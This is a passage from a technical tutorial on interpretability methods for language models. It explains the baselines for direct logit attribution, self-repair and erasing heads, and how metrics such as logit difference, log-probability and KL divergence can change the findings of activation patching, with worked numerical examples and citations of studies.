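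We might hope for a split of the log-probability that is exact for large changes too. The obstacle is the log-normaliser, because the log-normaliser of a sum is not the sum of the log-normalisers. For A, B and C on their own, the log-normalisers are 5.386, 2.494 and 2.494, which add up to 10.374, but the log-normaliser of the total logits is 7.440. What a component adds to the log-probability therefore depends on which other components are already there:

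| Components present | Log-probability of Paris |
|---|---|
| A | −1.386 |
| A and B | −0.494 |
| A and C | −1.494 |
| A, B and C | −0.440 |

Adding C before B lowers the log-probability by 0.108, while adding it after B raises it by 0.054. B and C together raise it by 0.946 in either order, but the order changes how much of that we attribute to each. Averaging a component's contribution over the possible orders gives its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. The Shapley values are 0.973 for B and −0.027 for C, which correctly sum to 0.946. With hundreds of components, however, there are far too many orders to try them all, and we lose the simplicity of direct logit attribution.

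### Choosing a baseline

Shift invariance rules out the raw contributions but does not determine which baseline to use. Each baseline measures something different, so the choice depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

A foil token suits a question about two specific answers, such as why the model preferred Paris to London. The contributions then add up exactly to the log-odds of the pair, and all other tokens drop out. The result can change completely with the foil:

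| Foil token | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Rome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the | 0 | 2 | 1 |

C opposes Paris when the comparison is with London, but supports it as strongly as B does when the comparison is with Rome. A very important component can also score zero. For example, one that detects that the next word should be a European capital may raise the logits of Paris and London by the same amount, which leaves the difference between them unchanged.

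Comparing against the mean over the vocabulary avoids choosing a foil, but it also counts a component's effects on implausible tokens, which may matter very little. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a learned feature that clearly promotes the number 15 but also raises the logits of unrelated tokens such as "gag", "duty" and "temper". They believe these side effects are essentially irrelevant. When the feature is active, "duty" is so unlikely that raising its logit hardly makes the model more likely to output it.

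Such effects can distort the centred contributions if they extend to many tokens. Suppose a model has 50,000 tokens, of which 20,000 are in scripts that do not suit the context and have a total probability of one in a million. If a component lowers only those tokens' logits, each by 5, its mean contribution is −2, so its centred contribution to Paris is 2, which is more than B's. Yet removing the component would multiply the odds of those 20,000 tokens by about 148, raising their total probability to only 0.015%.

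The probability-weighted mean gives this component a score of 0.000005, which reflects its small effect. But this baseline is local, so it describes only effects near the model's current prediction. If the component lowered the same 20,000 logits by 20 instead of 5, and their total probability was still one in a million, its score would be only 0.00002. Removing the component would then multiply the odds of those tokens by about 485 million and raise their total probability to 99.8%, because the component had been keeping it low. The centred contribution, which is 8 in this case, would have been a better indication of this effect.

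Locality also causes trouble when the model is confident. We can rewrite the score by separating token i from the rest:

z_i^(k) − Σ_j p_j z_j^(k) = (1 − p_i) × (z_i^(k) − the probability-weighted mean over the other tokens)

If Paris has a probability of 0.999, the first factor, 1 − p_i, is 0.001, and every component gets a score close to zero. These scores correctly describe the effect of small changes, since Paris has hardly any probability left to gain, but they are hard to compare across contexts. Dividing by 1 − p_i removes the factor and gives the first-order effect on the log-odds of Paris against all other tokens, which is the statistician's logit from the first section. In the worked example, B then scores 1.755 and C scores −0.330. This effectively compares Paris with a weighted average of the other tokens, in which London has about two-thirds of the weight.

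Using each baseline amounts to projecting a component's output onto a direction. The direction is w_i − μ for centring and w_i − w_j for a foil, and both are the same in every context. For the probability-weighted mean it is w_i − Σ_j p_j w_j, which has to be recalculated for each prediction.

### How researchers and their tools handle the constant

Direct logit attribution developed from the logit lens, a 2020 technique that applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through a model. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the same operation to the output of each layer. They used a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and prompts that require factual knowledge, such as a baseball player's name followed by "professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they reported the centred contribution to the most probable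 token. They centred logits throughout the study, both when attributing a logit to layers and when measuring the effect of an intervention.

Rushing and Nanda studied single attention heads and the token that actually came next in the text. They also centred the logits, explicitly to exclude changes that shift all logits equally.

Centring can also make an influential neuron look unimportant. The entropy neurons in the section on temperature change the model's confidence through the normalisation divisor, but their centred contributions are close to zero. Their raw contributions would not reveal this effect either, because the attribution formula holds the divisor fixed. However, a large equal contribution to every token can prompt a researcher to look further, and centring removes it.

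Many researchers leave the centring to software. TransformerLens is an open-source library for recording and altering the internal activations of models. Its older interface, *HookedTransformer*, subtracts μ from every row of W by default when it loads a model, which centres the contributions of every component at once. According to the documentation, this makes users less likely to be misled by "components that just add something to every logit".

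The older interface makes two other changes that are easy to confuse with this one. It multiplies the normalisation weights γ into W, so users can apply W directly to a component's normalised output. It also centres the weights that write to the residual stream, which removes the mean over a vector's coordinates, not the mean over tokens. LayerNorm would subtract the coordinate mean anyway.

Since version 3 of TransformerLens, the recommended interface keeps a model's original weights by default, so its logits match those of the published model, and the older interface is deprecated. Users can restore the old processing by switching on a compatibility mode, which TransformerLens describes as required for direct logit attribution and other analyses that rely on the processed weights. A researcher who moves an old script to the new interface without this step can therefore get different raw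 contributions even though the model's predictions have not changed. The missing centring would not affect a logit difference, but the script would have to multiply in γ itself to attribute that difference correctly.

Newer tools extend the method beyond whole heads and layers. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that draws attribution graphs, a term used by Ameisen and colleagues. The library replaces each MLP layer with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that predicts the layer's output from a small number of active features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. The graph shows how much each feature adds directly to later features and to the logits. To make these amounts exact, the library freezes the attention patterns as well as the normalisation divisors.

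By default, circuit-tracer explains the logits of the ten most probable tokens, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability. This limits the graph to tokens that matter for the prediction. Which baseline to subtract from each logit is a separate choice. Users can also ask for a graph of the difference between two logits, which cancels any contribution common to both tokens.

### Soft-capped models

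In a soft-capped model, the contributions add up to the logit before the cap, and adding the same constant to every logit at that point affects the prediction. TransformerLens therefore turns off centring for these models, even when a user requests it, and issues a warning that explains why. Gemma 2, which Hanna and colleagues use in both of their case studies, is one of these models.

Instead, a researcher has to carry the contributions through the cap before subtracting a baseline. To first order, the contribution of component k to the capped logit is its original contribution times the slope of the cap:

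(1 − tanh²(z_i / s)) × z_i^(k)

The researcher can then subtract any of the three baselines as before.

Suppose the worked example had a soft-cap with s = 30. The slope is 0.947 for Paris, whose logit is 7, and 0.961 for London, whose logit is 6. Component A still adds 4 to both logits before the cap, but its contribution after the cap is 3.790 for Paris and 3.844 for London. A therefore raises London's logit by 0.054 more than Paris's, whereas without the cap it had no effect on the difference between them. This is again a first-order estimate. Removing A completely would raise the capped difference between Paris and London from 0.954 to 0.993, a change of 0.039. The correction is small here because the logits are far below 30, but it grows as they approach the cap, where the slopes become much smaller.

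### The frozen divisor

Subtracting a baseline removes the free constant, but direct logit attribution has other limits that no baseline removes. One is that it holds the normalization divisor fixed. When a component changes, the length of the residual stream usually changes too, and this changes every logit. In an extreme case, the component that raised the third coordinate in the section on temperature halved all the logits, although its direct contribution to each was zero.

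Rushing and Nanda derived the size of the error. Let S be the divisor in the normal run and S′ the divisor after an intervention on a head in the last layer, with no other component responding. If D is the change in the head's direct contribution, the logit changes by

Δz_i = (S/S′ − 1) z_i + (S/S′) D

If a head contributes 0.5 to a token's centred logit of 15, direct logit attribution predicts that removing the head lowers the logit by 0.5. But if removing it also makes the divisor 2% smaller, so that S/S′ is about 1.02, the actual change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, because the smaller divisor amplifies the other components' contributions. The first term depends on the logit's offset, which is another reason for centring. Without centring, a twin whose raw logits are all 100 lower would have a first term of 0.02 × (−85) = −1.7 instead of 0.3.

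Removing a head that makes a large contribution usually shrinks the divisor. In one head of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens to which the head contributed most. When they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, the divisor shrank for 91% of these tokens. When they set the output to zero, it shrank for all of them. Their explanation is that a head with a large contribution tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the total vector. For another head in the last layer, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head's direct contribution was positive. No attention or MLP layer followed these heads, so only the divisor could have caused this.

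Baroni and colleagues' versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm provide a check on this account, because their divisor is constant and direct logit attribution gives each component's exact direct effect on the logits.

### Indirect effects and self-repair

Even an exact direct effect is only part of what a component does. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits, leaving out the normalisation, as

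z = W(u + R(u))

where u is the output of one attention head and R(u) is everything that later layers compute after receiving it. The direct effect is Wu, and the indirect effect is WR(u). An early head that identifies the country in a question may contribute nothing directly to the logit of its capital, because a later layer supplies the answer. Its direct contribution is then zero with any baseline, however essential the head is.

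McGrath and colleagues replaced each layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts and measured how far the centred logit of the original top token fell. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the layer's direct contribution. One might expect a larger fall for an important component, since removing it should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers.

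Part of the explanation is that later layers compensate, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. In one example, when they disrupted attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the top token. The model was trained without dropout, so it had not learned to compensate by coping with missing activations.

Rushing and Nanda found the same behaviour, which they call self-repair, when they disrupted single heads on ordinary text. They measure it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If disrupting a head removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair occurred across several model families and sizes. They attribute possibly 30% of it to the normalisation divisor, and part of the rest to small sets of MLP neurons that differ from prompt to prompt.

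Self-repair also varied widely between tokens, from negligible to larger than the head's original contribution. When it was larger, the model did better without the head. Reducing all direct contributions by a fixed percentage therefore can't correct for self-repair.

Attribution graphs recover some indirect effects because they trace how features influence one another before reaching the logits. But they hold the attention patterns fixed, so they can miss the main step. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model three options for the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly answered B. The graph traced the answer to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but did not show how the model had identified 1945. That information had influenced the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

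### Components that erase each other's output

The attribution formula credits a component with everything it adds to the residual stream, even if a later component removes it. Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components might remove what earlier ones added to free up space, since a transformer has far more heads and neurons than the residual stream has coordinates.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a small transformer with four layers and a residual stream of 512 coordinates. To follow the output b of a head through the network, they calculated how much of it remained in the residual stream x at each later point:

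projection ratio = (x · b) / (b · b)

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and a ratio of 0 means it is gone. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 until the attention heads of the third layer, where it dropped to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to the first-layer head, and together they typically removed 90.7% of its output.

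Janiak and colleagues then prevented these six heads from reading the first head's output, and 91% of that output remained after the layer. The six heads had therefore been responding to that output, not writing in the opposite direction by coincidence.

This distorts the attributions. Janiak and colleagues took the model's two most probable tokens at each position in 30 samples of text and calculated how much the first head and the erasing heads contributed to the difference between the two tokens' logits. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part that depended on reading the first head's output. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of what the first head seemed to contribute.

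They also built prompts on which the method fails. The first head's output happens to align with the output embeddings of a few tokens, including "bottom". For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top", and direct logit attribution attributes a substantial share of this difference to the head. But when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, 300 times, the head still appeared to favour "bottom" by nearly the same amount. Three further prompts gave the same result. For the four other heads with the largest contributions on these prompts, replacing the input changed the attribution drastically, as expected of heads that use the context.

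All of these results are logit differences, so the free constant cancels and centring would not change them. Adding the contributions of the first head and the six erasing heads would better estimate their joint effect, but a researcher would first have to discover that these heads interact.

The experiment covered a single head in a small model, but there are signs of the same behaviour in larger models. In the Chinchilla model, McGrath and colleagues saw several MLP layers contribute negatively to the top token when an earlier attention layer contributed strongly to it. When they disrupted the attention layer, the negative contributions also shrank. This reduced the fall in the logit, so erasure can also produce self-repair.

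Janiak and colleagues recommend testing a component on prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant bias toward one token averages out. They also recommend combining direct logit attribution with activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its value from another input and reruns the later layers.

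## Choosing between logits, logit differences, log-probabilities and probabilities

Direct logit attribution divides the logits of a single run among the model's components. To find out what a component causes, including its effects through later layers, researchers change its output, rerun the model and compare the two predictions. They need a metric that reduces the change in the distribution to one number. Of the common metrics, only the raw logit depends on the free constant. The others can still disagree, sometimes about whether a component helps or hurts an answer.

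### How a metric scores an intervention

The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average over many texts. Activation patching instead inserts the component's output from another prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure as three runs. The clean run stores the model's activations on "The Eiffel Tower is in". The corrupted run uses a prompt with a different answer, "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but restores one component's activation from the clean run. If the model answers "Paris", restoring that activation was enough to recover the answer.

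For a metric m, the effect of the patch is m(patched) − m(corrupted). Researchers often divide this by the gap between the first two runs:

normalised effect = (m(patched) − m(corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted))

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean value.

Researchers can also insert a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that this is not equivalent to restoring a clean activation in the corrupted run. Restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can supply the answer, restoring one brings the answer back. Corrupting one has no effect because the other still works, so no choice of metric would reveal the corrupted head's role.

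### One intervention, six metrics

Suppose an intervention changes the logits of the running example from (3, 2, 1, 0) to (5, 4, 1, 0). Paris rises from a probability of 0.644 to 0.718 and London from 0.237 to 0.264. Rome falls from 0.087 to 0.013, and "the" from 0.032 to 0.005. Here is the effect on Paris, with London as the foil token:

| Metric | Formula | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
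| Raw logit | z_i | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Centred logit | z_i − mean(z) | 1.5 | 2.5 | +1 |
| Logit difference | z_i − z_j | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-probability | z_i − LSE(z) | −0.440 | −0.331 | +0.109 |
| Probability | exp(z_i − LSE(z)) | 0.644 | 0.718 | +0.074 |
| KL divergence | Σ_j p_j log(p_j / p′_j) | | | 0.130 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has no separate before and after values, because it compares the original distribution p with the new distribution p′ directly.

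In a twin model the first row could be different, but the other five would not.

The five metrics disagree because the intervention changed a whole distribution, and each metric summarises that change in one number. The centred logit, the logit difference and the log-probability all take the rise of 2 in the logit of Paris and subtract, respectively, the rise in the mean logit (1), in the logit of London (2) and in the log-normaliser (1.891). The intervention raised the logits of Paris and London equally relative to those of Rome and "the", so whether it promoted Paris depends on what we compare Paris with.

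The metrics also differ in whether separate effects add up. Suppose that component A caused the rise in the Paris logit and component B the rise in the London logit, and that neither affected anything else:

| Metric | A alone | B alone | Sum | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Centred logit | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| Logit difference | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
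| Log-probability | +0.368 | −0.922 | −0.554 | +0.109 |
| Probability | +0.286 | −0.388 | −0.101 | +0.074 |
| KL divergence | 0.344 | 0.448 | 0.792 | 0.130 |

A researcher who measured the effects of A and B on the log-probability of Paris separately and added them would conclude that the pair lowers it, when it actually raises it. The first three metrics are weighted sums of logits, so direct effects on them do add up if the normalisation divisor is held fixed. When a change also alters the outputs of later layers, effects on the logits need not add up either.

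### What each metric measures

A change in the raw logit describes the arithmetic of one particular network and is useful for checking that a set of attributions adds up to the number the network computed. Heimersheim and Nanda call it "somewhat unprincipled" as a patching metric because of its arbitrary baseline, but they find it tends to work in practice and often matches the log-probability. The two match when the log-normaliser barely changes between runs, which a researcher can confirm only by computing it.

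A change in a token's centred logit measures how its logit moved relative to the average over the vocabulary, however improbable most of those tokens are. In the example, Paris's centred logit rose by 1 even though the logit difference between Paris and London, the only other likely token, stayed the same.

A change in logit difference shows whether a token became more likely relative to one chosen alternative, such as Paris relative to London. As in direct logit attribution, a component that raises every city's logit equally contributes nothing to the difference, which helps isolate whatever distinguishes Paris from London. But the difference would also stay the same if every city's logit fell equally and the model stopped predicting cities.

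The logit difference can even rise because a patch has damaged the model, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and the corrupted run gives Rome a probability of 0.5 and Paris 0.005, while the clean run gives the reverse. The logit of Paris minus that of Rome is −4.6 in the corrupted run and 4.6 in the clean run. If a patch damages the model so badly that it gives every token the same probability, the difference becomes 0. The normalised effect is then 0.5, as if the patch had restored half of the behaviour. But the log-probability of Paris falls from −5.3 to −10.8, which shows that the patch has made the model worse at predicting Paris.

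A change in log-probability shows whether a token became more likely relative to all the others together. For the token that came next, this change equals the change in the loss with the sign reversed. It doesn't show whether the model raised the token's own logit or lowered those of other tokens, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that different mechanisms probably do these two things. A component that promotes all cities also raises the log-probability of Paris.

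Probability is the most familiar measure, and it suits questions about how often a model will produce a token. But the same change in a logit can change the probability by very different amounts, depending on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.881, but only from 0.001 to 0.007 or from 0.99 to 0.999. The log-probability flattens only as the probability approaches 1. Heimersheim and Nanda show the effect in a patching experiment on GPT-2 Medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest increase in the logit difference produces a jump in probability, after which both the probability and the log-probability level off. The rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15 and hardly changes elsewhere, so a researcher who looked only at the rank would single out a different layer from one who looked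 only at the probability.

KL divergence measures how much the whole prediction changed. Substituting the formula for the log-probabilities gives

KL(p‖p′) = ΔLSE(z) − Σ_j p_j Δz_j

If every logit rises by c, both terms equal c and the divergence is zero. The divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the change favoured Paris. It also depends on the order of the two distributions. In the example, it is 0.130 when we weight by the original probabilities and 0.073 when we weight by the new ones.

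For small logit changes, KL divergence is approximately half the variance of the changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent approximation. Doubling a small change therefore roughly quadruples the divergence, which is one reason the effects of separate components don't sum to their combined effect. If the logits of Paris and London had risen by only 0.2, the approximation would give 0.0021 and the exact value would be 0.0020. For the full rise of 2, it gives 0.210, well above the true 0.130.

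### Where the logit difference became standard

Much of the preference for logit differences goes back to a study of GPT-2 Small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is the indirect object, "Mary", and the natural wrong answer to compare it with is the repeated name, "John".

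Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was higher in 99.3% of them. Yet the correct name's average probability was only 49%. A logit difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name, so most of the remaining probability must usually have gone to tokens other than the two names. The logit difference is a good measure of how well the model chooses between the names, but it doesn't measure whether the model predicts a name at all.

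To find the heads that make this choice, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the change reach the logits only through paths that skip other attention heads. This greatly reduced the logit difference for three heads and greatly increased it for two others, so those two normally work against the correct name. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and suggested that they protect the model from large losses when it is wrong.

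They eventually assembled 26 attention heads into a circuit, a subset of the model's components that should account for the behaviour. When they replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages, the circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so they credited it with 87% of the model's performance. This score doesn't show that the circuit also reproduces the 49% probability.

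In another of their tests, adding a sentence that mentioned John once more barely changed the average logit difference, from 3.55 to 3.64, but raised the average probability of the correct name from 49% to 59%. John had too little probability to account for most of that increase, so it probably came mostly from tokens other than names.

### Experiments in which the metric changed the finding

Zhang and Nanda compared metrics on the same interventions. One of their experiments concerned an influential claim from 2022 that GPT models retrieve facts mainly in the MLP layers at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower". They used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts, restoring the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at each token position. They then divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens:

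| How they corrupted the prompt | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the subject with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to the subject's embeddings | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is replaced, results measured in probability strongly support the claim, while those measured in logit difference favor the last token only slightly. When noise is added, the two metrics rank the positions differently. This may be because probability is most sensitive in the middle of its range, so it exaggerates the effect of patches that bring the correct answer close to the top.

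In the other experiment, Zhang and Nanda tried to rediscover the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. They corrupted 500 sentences by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer. They then restored one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. They detected both negative name movers when they used logit difference or KL divergence, but only one when they used probability.

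Patching the missed head could lower the original answer's average probability by at most 0.03, because that was its average in the corrupted runs. The head scored −0.022, which fell short of the detection threshold of −0.027. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005 before any patching. Probability then detected neither negative head, while the logit difference could still detect both.

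Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend the logit difference, advise against probability and consider KL divergence a reasonable alternative. Their models had at most six billion parameters, and they only patched clean activations into corrupted runs. When corrupted activations are patched into clean runs instead, the correct answer starts with a higher probability, so a different limit would apply to a negative head's measured effect on that probability.

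Even after a researcher decides to use logits, the choice of comparison set can change which components appear important. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla picks the letter of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. Because the softmax ignores constant shifts, they had to subtract a baseline from each component's contribution to the correct letter. They considered the mean over the full vocabulary and the mean over A, B, C and D.

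They argued that each baseline has a drawback. The full mean gives credit to components that only lower the logits of tokens other than the four letters, while the letter mean misses components that identify the letters as the possible answers. By shift invariance, these can be the same components, because lowering every other token's logit by 1 has exactly the same effect on the prediction as raising all four letters' logits by 1. Both changes score about 1 with the full mean and 0 with the letter mean. Choosing a baseline therefore means deciding whether knowing to answer with a letter is part of the behaviour under study.

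Lieberum and colleagues used the letter mean because they wanted to know how the model selects the correct letter. Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 components accounted for 80% of all positive direct contributions. They then took these components' outputs on one question, inserted them into a run on another question and scored the result against the first question's answer. This recovered most of the model's accuracy and most of its full-vocabulary loss. However, both prompts were multiple-choice questions, so the rest of the model could still supply the preference for letters, and the loss doesn't show that the 45 components could produce that preference themselves.

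### What current benchmarks use

The logit difference is now built into benchmarks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods for finding circuits on four tasks: Wang and colleagues' name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each input comes with a counterfactual input, and the metric m compares the logits of the two inputs' correct answers. The faithfulness of a circuit is

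f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

where the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. The free constants cancel within each m. If all three runs used a different temperature, that would cancel in the ratio.

A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 has the same logit difference as the full model, but it can still assign different probabilities to the tokens. If the full model's logits were (3, 2, 1, 0) and the circuit's were (5, 4, 1, 0), the logit difference between Paris and London would be 1 in both, but the KL divergence between their output distributions would be 0.130.

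Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers. Whether that is desirable depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues report two scores, both computed over circuits of many sizes. One averages f and rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other averages the distance between f and 1 and rewards circuits that behave like the full model, including its mistakes. They acknowledge that "No choice of m is perfect" and that the metric, like the counterfactual input, defines the task.

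More recently, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the MLP neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B match verbs to subjects, as in "The parents are". They scored each circuit by the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the logit difference. Even when Arora and colleagues selected neurons without counterfactual sentences, they still compared the correct verb form with the wrong one.

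### When there is no single foil

Verb agreement and the name task both have an obvious wrong answer, but many behaviours don't. An idiom's figurative and literal readings, for example, each allow many different next words. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) therefore collects a set of continuations for each reading, adds up the probabilities within each set and measures how an intervention changes the totals.

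Lieberum and colleagues had a smaller version of the problem when they relabelled the answers with numbers. The model split its probability between several forms of the same answer, such as the numeral and the word "one", so they scored the total probability of those forms.

Totals of probabilities flatten near 0 and 1 like single probabilities. To avoid this, a researcher can take the log-odds between two sets of tokens F and L:

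log(Σ_{i∈F} p_i / Σ_{j∈L} p_j) = log Σ_{i∈F} exp(z_i) − log Σ_{j∈L} exp(z_j)

When each set contains one token, this is an ordinary logit difference, and the free constant cancels for sets of any size. In the running example, the log-odds of Paris or London against Rome or "the" rise from 2 to 4, which describes the intervention's effect better than any of the six metrics does. Unlike a logit difference between two tokens, the log-odds between larger sets generally can't be split into a sum of contributions from each component.

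In ordinary text, a researcher may know which token came next but have no particular rival in mind. The log-probability of that token is then a natural choice, since it includes every rival, weighted by the exponential of its logit. If the researcher has no particular token in mind either, KL divergence doesn't require choosing one. Mudarisov and colleagues used it on text from Wikipedia and the web to find which changes to a hidden state affect the prediction. At almost every layer, changes along the directions that were important according to their theory had an effect orders of magnitude larger than changes of the same size in other directions. A logit difference would have missed any direction that affected only the logits of tokens outside the chosen pair.

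Because of this breadth, KL divergence is also affected by changes unrelated to the behaviour under study. Heimersheim and Nanda mention this drawback, but they also see an advantage, because leaving out components that oppose the correct answer can't improve a circuit's score.

### Comparing two models

Two models that make the same predictions can still have different raw logits, because the free constant can differ between them in every context. Under certain conditions, though, their final hidden states must be closely related. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) takes these conditions from earlier work.

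Suppose that both models have the same vocabulary and the same number of coordinates d in the final hidden state, and that neither has output biases. Write h and w_i for the hidden state and output embeddings of the first model, and h′ and w′_i for those of the second. If the probabilities are equal, so are the logit differences. For every token i and a fixed reference token r,

(w_i − w_r) · h = (w′_i − w′_r) · h′

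Choose d tokens for which the vectors w_i − w_r are linearly independent. Make these vectors the rows of a matrix D, and the second model's corresponding vectors the rows of D′. Then Dh = D′h′, and since D is invertible,

h = D⁻¹D′h′

The matrix D⁻¹D′ is the same in every context, so a single linear transformation turns the second model's hidden states into the first's. If the first model's hidden states span all d dimensions, the transformation is also invertible. This result is called linear identifiability. For example, if a linear classifier can classify statements as true or false from one model's final hidden states, another linear classifier can do so equally well from the other model's. The mean output embedding remains undetermined, as it was for twin models.

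Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, so Nielsen and colleagues asked what follows when the predictions are close. Very little follows if we measure closeness by KL divergence, because it weights each token by its probability. Two models can therefore assign very different log-probabilities to improbable tokens while the divergence between them stays small.

For instance, suppose one model has the logits (3, 2, 1, −10) and another has (3, 2, 1, −20). The last token has a probability of about 1.5 in a million in the first model and far less in the second. The KL divergence is only 0.000014, but the log-odds of the last token against each of the others differ by 10. The equations for h weight these log-odds and those between likely tokens equally, so the hidden states can differ considerably.

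Nielsen and colleagues therefore use the distance between centred logits. For a single context, this is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two models' centred logits, which is 8.66 in the example. Aitchison's followers use the same distance for compositions. To compare whole models, Nielsen and colleagues average the squared distance over contexts and take the square root. They prove that if this value is small, the two models' hidden states are nearly linearly related, provided the logits vary enough in every direction that the hidden states can produce.

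The squared distance is always at least twice the KL divergence, so models with close logits must also have close predictions. The reverse bound requires every probability to be at least some positive number τ below 1/3:

distance² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

The bound is of little practical use. With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 then guarantees only that the distance is below about 153.

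To test the difference, Nielsen and colleagues trained "student" networks to imitate "teacher" networks, a technique called distillation. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher. Others minimised the squared or absolute differences between their centred logits and the teacher's. The tasks used artificial data with seven classes, photographs from CIFAR-100 and a set of synthetic bird images called SUB. The results are averages over five teachers with five students each.

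They measured the similarity between the students' and teachers' final representations by the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when the two are exactly linearly related:

| Task | Student's objective | Accuracy on classes | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | KL divergence | 0.999 | 0.580 |
| Artificial | Squared logit differences | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 0.480 | 0.515 |
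| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit differences | 0.493 | 0.763 |
| SUB | KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| SUB | Squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The SUB teachers also learned to represent attributes of the birds, such as the colour of the crest. A linear classifier could identify the correct attribute from a teacher's representation 92% of the time. Students trained on KL divergence classified the birds slightly better than their teachers, but a linear classifier could identify the attribute from their representations only 6% of the time, close to the 3% expected by chance. The figure was 72% for students trained on squared logit differences and 75% for those trained on absolute differences.

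These results confirm that accuracy is a poor guide to whether two models have similar representations. They are weaker evidence that KL divergence is a poor guide, because the students trained on logit differences also ended up with a lower KL divergence from their teachers on the artificial task and SUB than the students trained to minimise it. The students trained on logit differences may therefore have done better partly because logit differences were easier to optimise.

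Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested the distance on language models. With a large vocabulary, it would give tens of thousands of improbable tokens the same weight as the few plausible ones. They acknowledge that a student model might then copy noise. They also note that other researchers have found linear similarity between models trained with ordinary cross-entropy, so something else in training may produce similarity that KL divergence alone does not guarantee.

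### Matching the metric to the question

Computing a metric costs little compared with running the model, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several. When they disagree, the two researchers trust the logit difference most. That is sensible advice for tasks with a clear foil, but for other tasks a different metric may fit the question better:

| Question | Metric | What to report beside it |
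|---|---|---|
| Does a component affect the choice between two answers? | Logit difference | The log-probability of each answer |
| Does it affect the choice among a few candidates? | Logit minus the candidates' mean logit | The candidates' total probability |
| Does it favour one group of tokens over another? | Log-odds between the groups | The total probability of each group |
| Does it promote a token over the vocabulary in general? | Centred logit | The token's log-probability |
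| Does it make the observed next token more likely? | Log-probability | Logit differences from the main rivals |
| How often will the model produce a token? | Probability | The probability before the intervention |
| Does it change the prediction at all? | KL divergence | The order of the distributions, and the tokens that changed most |
| Do two models have linearly related final hidden states? | Distance between centred logits | The KL divergence, and the share of the distance due to improbable tokens |
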